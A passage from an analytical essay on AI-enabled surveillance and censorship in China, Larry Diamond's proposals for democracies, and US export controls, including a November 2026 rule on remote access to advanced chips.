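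The economists' results only partly fit Pei's argument. Cameras alone had no effect, as Pei might expect, but the effect of police AI hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. They did not measure informants or neighborhood committees, so their study cannot show how much the software depended on them. If Pei is right, a dictatorship without a party like China's cannot reproduce China's system by buying the equipment. Carrozza and colleagues agree that China built its digital tools on top of a human network, but they argue that exported, ready-made surveillance packages give governments without such a network a shortcut.

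Global figures do not settle that disagreement. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. They believe AI is a big factor in the increase. But the index covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, some of which do not require AI, and it measures what governments do rather than whether their methods work.

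The largest recent challenge to Chinese surveillance came in November 2022, when protests broke out across the country against the strict "zero-COVID" lockdowns that local officials had enforced for nearly three years. Opposition had been growing for months. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without writing anything forbidden, and the movement became known as the White Paper protests. Some directly criticized the central leadership and the political system. On December 7 the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the restrictions.

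Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this reversal as an example of threshold whiplash. It shows that a government can suffer serious consequences for controlling too many people at once. But the lockdowns were a public-health measure that confined people regardless of their politics, so anger at them is weak evidence about software designed to identify individual dissidents. As Anastasopoulos and Lian note, economic and administrative strain also contributed to the decision to end the lockdowns.

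The protests are evidence against the idea that China had achieved near-total control by 2022, but they do not contradict Beraja and colleagues, who found that AI makes unrest less likely and whose data end two years earlier. A grievance that affected almost everyone could overwhelm a system that works well enough against protests by a few dozen laid-off workers.

### Language models

China's government moved early to control the companies that build AI. Since March 2022 it has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization", and to update the registration when the algorithms change. Later rules for generative AI call for identity verification and human review of politically sensitive functions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see these rules as evidence of a continual struggle over how many errors to tolerate. The rules also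 give officials a say in how a system works before anyone uses it.

In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University said that after the government ordered companies to censor their models, the models stopped answering questions about forbidden people and events. Sometimes the censorship is in the app rather than the model. When Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall, its answer mentioned Mao Zedong and the whole conversation vanished, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. Pan said that nobody knows how often censorship disrupts ordinary tasks. She and her colleague Molly Roberts, of the University of California, San Diego, thought that Chinese models perform very well on most subjects.

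Roberts sees a larger change in how people get information. Social media had millions of authors, but only a few companies make the best language models. If a government blocks foreign models, most people will use the domestic ones it controls. This reverses the decentralization that Diamond valued in 2010. Chatbot users still write, but what they write goes to one company, which also supplies the answers. Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that powerful AI systems now support Chinese censorship in both public and private settings.

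There is less evidence on monitoring. Roberts thought AI could sort the information a government collects faster than people can, and could free it from relying on human agents whose interests differ from its own. Pan was less sure that this would make control easier, because the same models are also greatly increasing the amount of text the government has to read. Neither thought AI inherently favors rulers or citizens. Pan recalled that people had once called social media "liberation technology" too, and that it changed how people organize but democracy did not follow.

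### Henchmen and organizers

Even with perfect surveillance, a ruler would learn only whom to punish. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who carry out the punishment can still shirk, defect or disobey. Their ability to refuse is the part of the labor limit that concerns Amodei most, and AI could weaken it even without armed drones. Maria Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), argues that officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and that autocrats will use AI to find them.

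China has tried something similar against corruption with Zero Trust, a system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, thinks it probably worked too well, because it could identify dishonest officials whom the government still needed.

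Replacing officials altogether would avoid this problem, and Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's bureaucrats. But Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler who did so would come to depend on the few engineers who run the system. These "digital praetorians", named after the guards who betrayed Roman emperors, could hide a threat or delay a warning, and the ruler would not understand the work well enough to notice. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for all customers until the government lifted the order on June 30.

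The risk from foreign suppliers is therefore real, but betrayal by engineers is still hypothetical and depends on AI systems continuing to need engineers. Gunitsky expects that they will for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who believes the systems will soon run themselves.

Organization also matters to a ruler's opponents, a theme Diamond returned to in *A New Day for Democracy* (2026). He suggested that October 25, 2026, might come to mark "the beginning of the end of the democratic recession", the worldwide decline that he dates from about 2006. On that day Serbian voters defeated the party of President Aleksandar Vučić, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat the son of his authoritarian predecessor, and the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado returned to her country.

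Diamond uses Serbia to show what organization can do. After a railway station canopy collapsed and killed sixteen people, students protested weekly against corruption, and in March 2025 more than 300,000 people joined a rally in Belgrade. The movement had no visible leaders, but Diamond, drawing on an account by the Serbian activist Srdja Popovic, credited it with "a deep structure of organization" that prepared for the election and found respected candidates for all 250 seats in parliament. He contrasted it with Egypt, where a leaderless movement failed, and Bangladesh, where students helped to drive out a despot in 2024 but one party is again becoming dominant. Feldstein and Joshi emphasize the Bangladeshi protesters' smartphones and social media accounts, which helped to bring down the government but did not determine what replaced it.

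The Serbian students won even though Vučić's party dominated the country's political institutions and media, as McFaul notes in *A Good Few Days for Democracy* (2026). But the party's opponents could run for parliament, and nearly 70 percent of voters turned out, the most since the breakup of Yugoslavia, according to Froman in *The Demise of Democracy Isn't Here Yet* (2026). China has no national election that an opposition party can enter. It also breaks up organizations long before they reach the size of the Serbian movement, as it did with Xu Zhiyong's small circle.

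Serbia therefore does not test Diamond's warning about China, which concerned a state able to stop such a movement from forming. The election is more relevant to the claim by Carrozza and colleagues that AI most helps governments that are still becoming autocratic, since Vučić's was one of these and lost. But one election cannot settle whether they are right without evidence of how much AI surveillance his government used against the students and whether that surveillance made organizing harder.

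## What Diamond would have democracies do

Diamond ended his 2010 essay with a list of things rich democracies could do, mostly to help people in censored countries get online and use the internet safely. His later proposals are more defensive. They concern what China learns, buys and broadcasts inside democracies, and whether those democracies can stay ahead in technology.

### Helping people past the censors

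Diamond wrote in 2010 that more than three dozen states filtered the internet or denied their citizens access to it. He wanted democracies to pay for better software for getting around the filters and to subsidize its distribution. Some of the existing programs had to be installed, so people who relied on internet cafés could not use them. Filters blocked many of the web-based alternatives. Most of the tools required some technical skill, and not all of them hid the user's identity.

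He also asked for stronger encryption, so that people could organize without the police reading their messages. The free program Tor already sent encrypted traffic through several relays around the world, which made it hard to intercept. But a government that controls the internet providers can cut off internet access, as Burma's did in 2007. Satellite access would solve this because it bypasses national networks, though Diamond thought it would help only if dishes and subscriptions became much cheaper. Iranians have since smuggled in terminals for SpaceX's Starlink service.

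Diamond also proposed that democracies support technology firms when dictatorships demand their users' data, and ban the export of advanced filtering and surveillance technology to repressive governments. Governments adopted a weaker version of this ban in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls, added internet surveillance systems to its list of goods that need a license. China does not belong to the group. Diamond's proposed ban covered only advanced technology, but he noted that some governments censored with ordinary commercial filters, which schools and offices also buy.

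The tools he wanted have depended heavily on American money. At the Hoover Institution's 2025 event *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future*, the German security researcher Valentin Weber credited the US government with early funding for Tor and the encrypted messaging app Signal. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, said that some American funding for such work was no longer available. Diamond told Ge in a 2025 interview, *Democracy in Blue Jeans*, that the Trump administration had dismantled much of what the United States used to support democracy abroad, including its aid agency and the broadcaster Voice of America. He wanted Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea to do more.

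### Scores, sanctions and semiconductors

In *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* (2018), Mitchell and Diamond called on every "decent society" to distinguish clearly between private scoring and public systems in which a score could determine people's rights and privileges "without recourse". Their example of private scoring was the American FICO score, which lenders use to see whether someone has repaid past debts. If a government used the same score to decide who could board a train, a person who missed a payment could lose the freedom to travel and have nobody to appeal to.

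The principle applies readily to AI. A police force or welfare office would need legal authority to use a risk score bought from a company, and the person scored would need a way to challenge the result. Mitchell and Diamond did not work out such rules. They also drew too sharp a contrast between Chinese and American companies' duties to the state. In January 2018, weeks before their article appeared, Congress had renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which compelled American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A court supervises that program and companies can contest an order, so the two systems are far from equivalent. But democracies also need laws on when the state may obtain private data.

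*Ill Winds* moved from principles to a program against Russian and Chinese influence, which Diamond summarized in his January 2020 article. He wanted the United States to protect its voting and registration systems from foreign interference, watch for Chinese attempts to misappropriate inventions and digital data, ban anonymous shell companies, and strengthen the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. He also recommended using the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the United States freeze the assets of foreign officials who abuse human rights. This approach punishes the people who order surveillance, wherever they bought the equipment. The United States used the Act in July 2020 against Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang, and against the regional police.

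According to CDDRL, Diamond also edited two collective works, *China's Influence and American Interests* (2019) with the China scholar Orville Schell, and *Silicon Triangle* (2023) with Schell and James O. Ellis Jr., a retired admiral. The first recommended "constructive vigilance" toward China, based on openness about Chinese funding and contacts, the integrity of American institutions, and reciprocity. The second addressed the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. Its contributors favored more production in the United States and partner countries and closer ties to Taiwan. As an editor, Diamond endorsed the general direction of both books, but the detailed recommendations came from working groups and chapter authors and may not all reflect his views.

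### Staying ahead of China

By 2025 he worried that democracies would lose the power to carry out any such program. Opening the event at the Hoover Institution, he called China "neo totalitarian" and said that its surveillance technology was reaching less advanced countries faster and faster, including some that were formally democratic. If the balance of power shifted toward China, democracies would have less leverage to restrain these transfers, and perhaps less will to help the people resisting them. He therefore objected to American cuts in research funding and limits on visas for foreign scientists, saying, "There are very few things that worry me more than this right now."

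Diamond told Ge that refusing visas to Chinese students because of their nationality was "a disastrous policy", since many graduate programs in science and engineering depend on them and some will stay. For security, he would vet applicants in fields such as computer science and bioengineering, especially those from universities tied to China's military, and admit the rest.

He was less patient with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which he called "an incremental propaganda tool". He wanted the United States to ban it unless its owner sold it and the buyer "radically transformed" it, and he thought Taiwan should ban it too. In 2010 he had criticized an Australian plan to make internet providers block a long list of sites. The two positions are compatible if he objects to who controls TikTok rather than to what people post there, but a ban silences ordinary users either way. It may also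 fail to keep them off Chinese apps. Mok recalled that when an American ban looked imminent, many young users moved to Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app. Limits on tracking and targeted advertising, the business model Diamond had criticized in 2019, would cover both TikTok and its American rivals.

Diamond co-leads Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator, where Mok is a research scholar. Mok's own proposals concern the technical standards that determine how networks work. China wants to move decisions about these standards from open engineering bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, to United Nations agencies where governments have more control. Its "New IP" proposal, which other countries rejected, would have given states more central control over the internet. Mok urged democracies to put money and people into the open engineering bodies.

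Diamond did not set out a policy on generative AI at the event or in his remarks to Ge. He has written little about controls on computer chips, the most active area of AI policy toward China.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chip controls are much broader than the ban Diamond proposed in 2010 on exporting filtering and surveillance equipment, because advanced chips can train almost any kind of AI. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In 2023 it extended the license requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes that extension as still in force. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

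Chinese companies could still rent access to American chips that they were not allowed to buy. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on American chips in Malaysia without a license. BIS (2026) says the new rule is designed to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

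The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier mainly needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. It also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

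A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Overseas data centers that serve customers from the embargoed countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

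Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the threshold. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). TikTok depends on such a system. The rule repeals an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of some model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. The United States has also loosened one of its direct controls. Since January 2026, officials have been able to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, if sellers meet conditions on American supply, testing and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

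The remote-access test depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. It may cover a Chinese drug company that trains a large model abroad, but it does not cover an African police force that buys Chinese cameras. The Commerce Department had earlier come much closer to what Diamond had proposed when, in October 2019, it restricted sales of American technology to iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and other Chinese companies because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs.

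### Whether controls come too late

China already makes and exports its own surveillance equipment. At the Hoover Institution event, Weber said he would bet that it was in every country in the world, and thought its spread would be very difficult to stop. Ecuador paid for such equipment with oil. In Uganda, employees of the Chinese company Huawei trained police to use it and to get into dissidents' phones. Chip restrictions may delay the next model, but they are an even weaker control once a capable model is free to download, because they cannot take away a model the police already have. Weber said that within weeks of DeepSeek's success, thousands of Chinese police officers were learning to use it to write reports and search video, and that poorer provinces could now afford AI they had gone without.

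These facts weaken the case for export controls as a way to stop surveillance from spreading. The ban Diamond proposed in 2010 could still serve a purpose, because it targeted Western companies, which democracies can regulate. He proposed it because such companies had supplied dictatorships, a fact sometimes cited as proof of hypocrisy. A ban would at least stop democracies from helping, even if the buyer then turned to a Chinese supplier.

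Countries offered the equipment can also refuse it. Weber described how an opposition senator in the Philippines helped stop a Chinese "smart city" project by raising it as a national security issue, and how activists in Belgrade mapped the city's Chinese cameras. These methods need a parliament or a public that can object, so they are much better suited to the partly democratic countries Diamond was worried about than to dictatorships. Mok added that Cambodia had failed to copy the Great Firewall, partly because its government did not control the telephone companies as China's does.

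### Surveillance and manipulation at home

Mok's larger worry was that democracies were "losing the moral high ground". Many of them, alarmed by online fraud, have considered giving the police a way into encrypted messages, and he warned that criminals would soon find the same way in. This bears directly on Diamond's 2010 proposals because a dissident in Tehran and a suspect in London may use the same app, and a democracy that orders the app's makers to weaken its encryption weakens it for both.

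Diamond's view of the United States makes limits at home more urgent. He told Ge that the country was becoming a less liberal democracy, that President Trump had "authoritarian instincts", and that Congress and the Supreme Court had done little to restrain him. If he is right, a rule that keeps commercial data and AI scores out of government hands would also protect against future American governments. Diamond has written much more about foreign threats than about such rules in his policy proposals.

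AI could also distort how citizens take part in politics. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) examines popular initiatives, which let citizens put a law to a vote by gathering enough signatures. The effort of gathering them has served as a rough test of public support. AI can now draft the law, find likely signers and write a different appeal to each voter, so a well-funded group could pass the test with little real backing. In Altman's imagined case, set in 2029, invented mothers and retired soldiers fill online forums with support for mass deportation, and the measure wins 58 percent of the vote.

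Altman's real examples are less conclusive. A fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing vote-rigging circulated days before the 2023 election, but Altman claims only that it may have affected the result. He also cites the 2016 Brexit vote, which came years before today's generative AI. He proposes independent audits of algorithms, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and watermarks on AI-generated content, though watermarks would do little against a campaign using a model that doesn't add them.

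Diamond has described one small example of what a public-interest platform might do. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab holds structured discussions among people who disagree about politics. These are expensive in person because the organizers must pay for flights and moderators. The lab's online version uses "a simple form of artificial intelligence" to pose questions, keep the conversation respectful and make sure everyone gets a turn, he told Gultasli in *Professor Diamond*. He believes this makes it possible to hold such discussions on a much larger scale. However, each group has at most about 20 people, who must agree to take part, while the campaign Altman imagines would reach voters who never chose to join a discussion.
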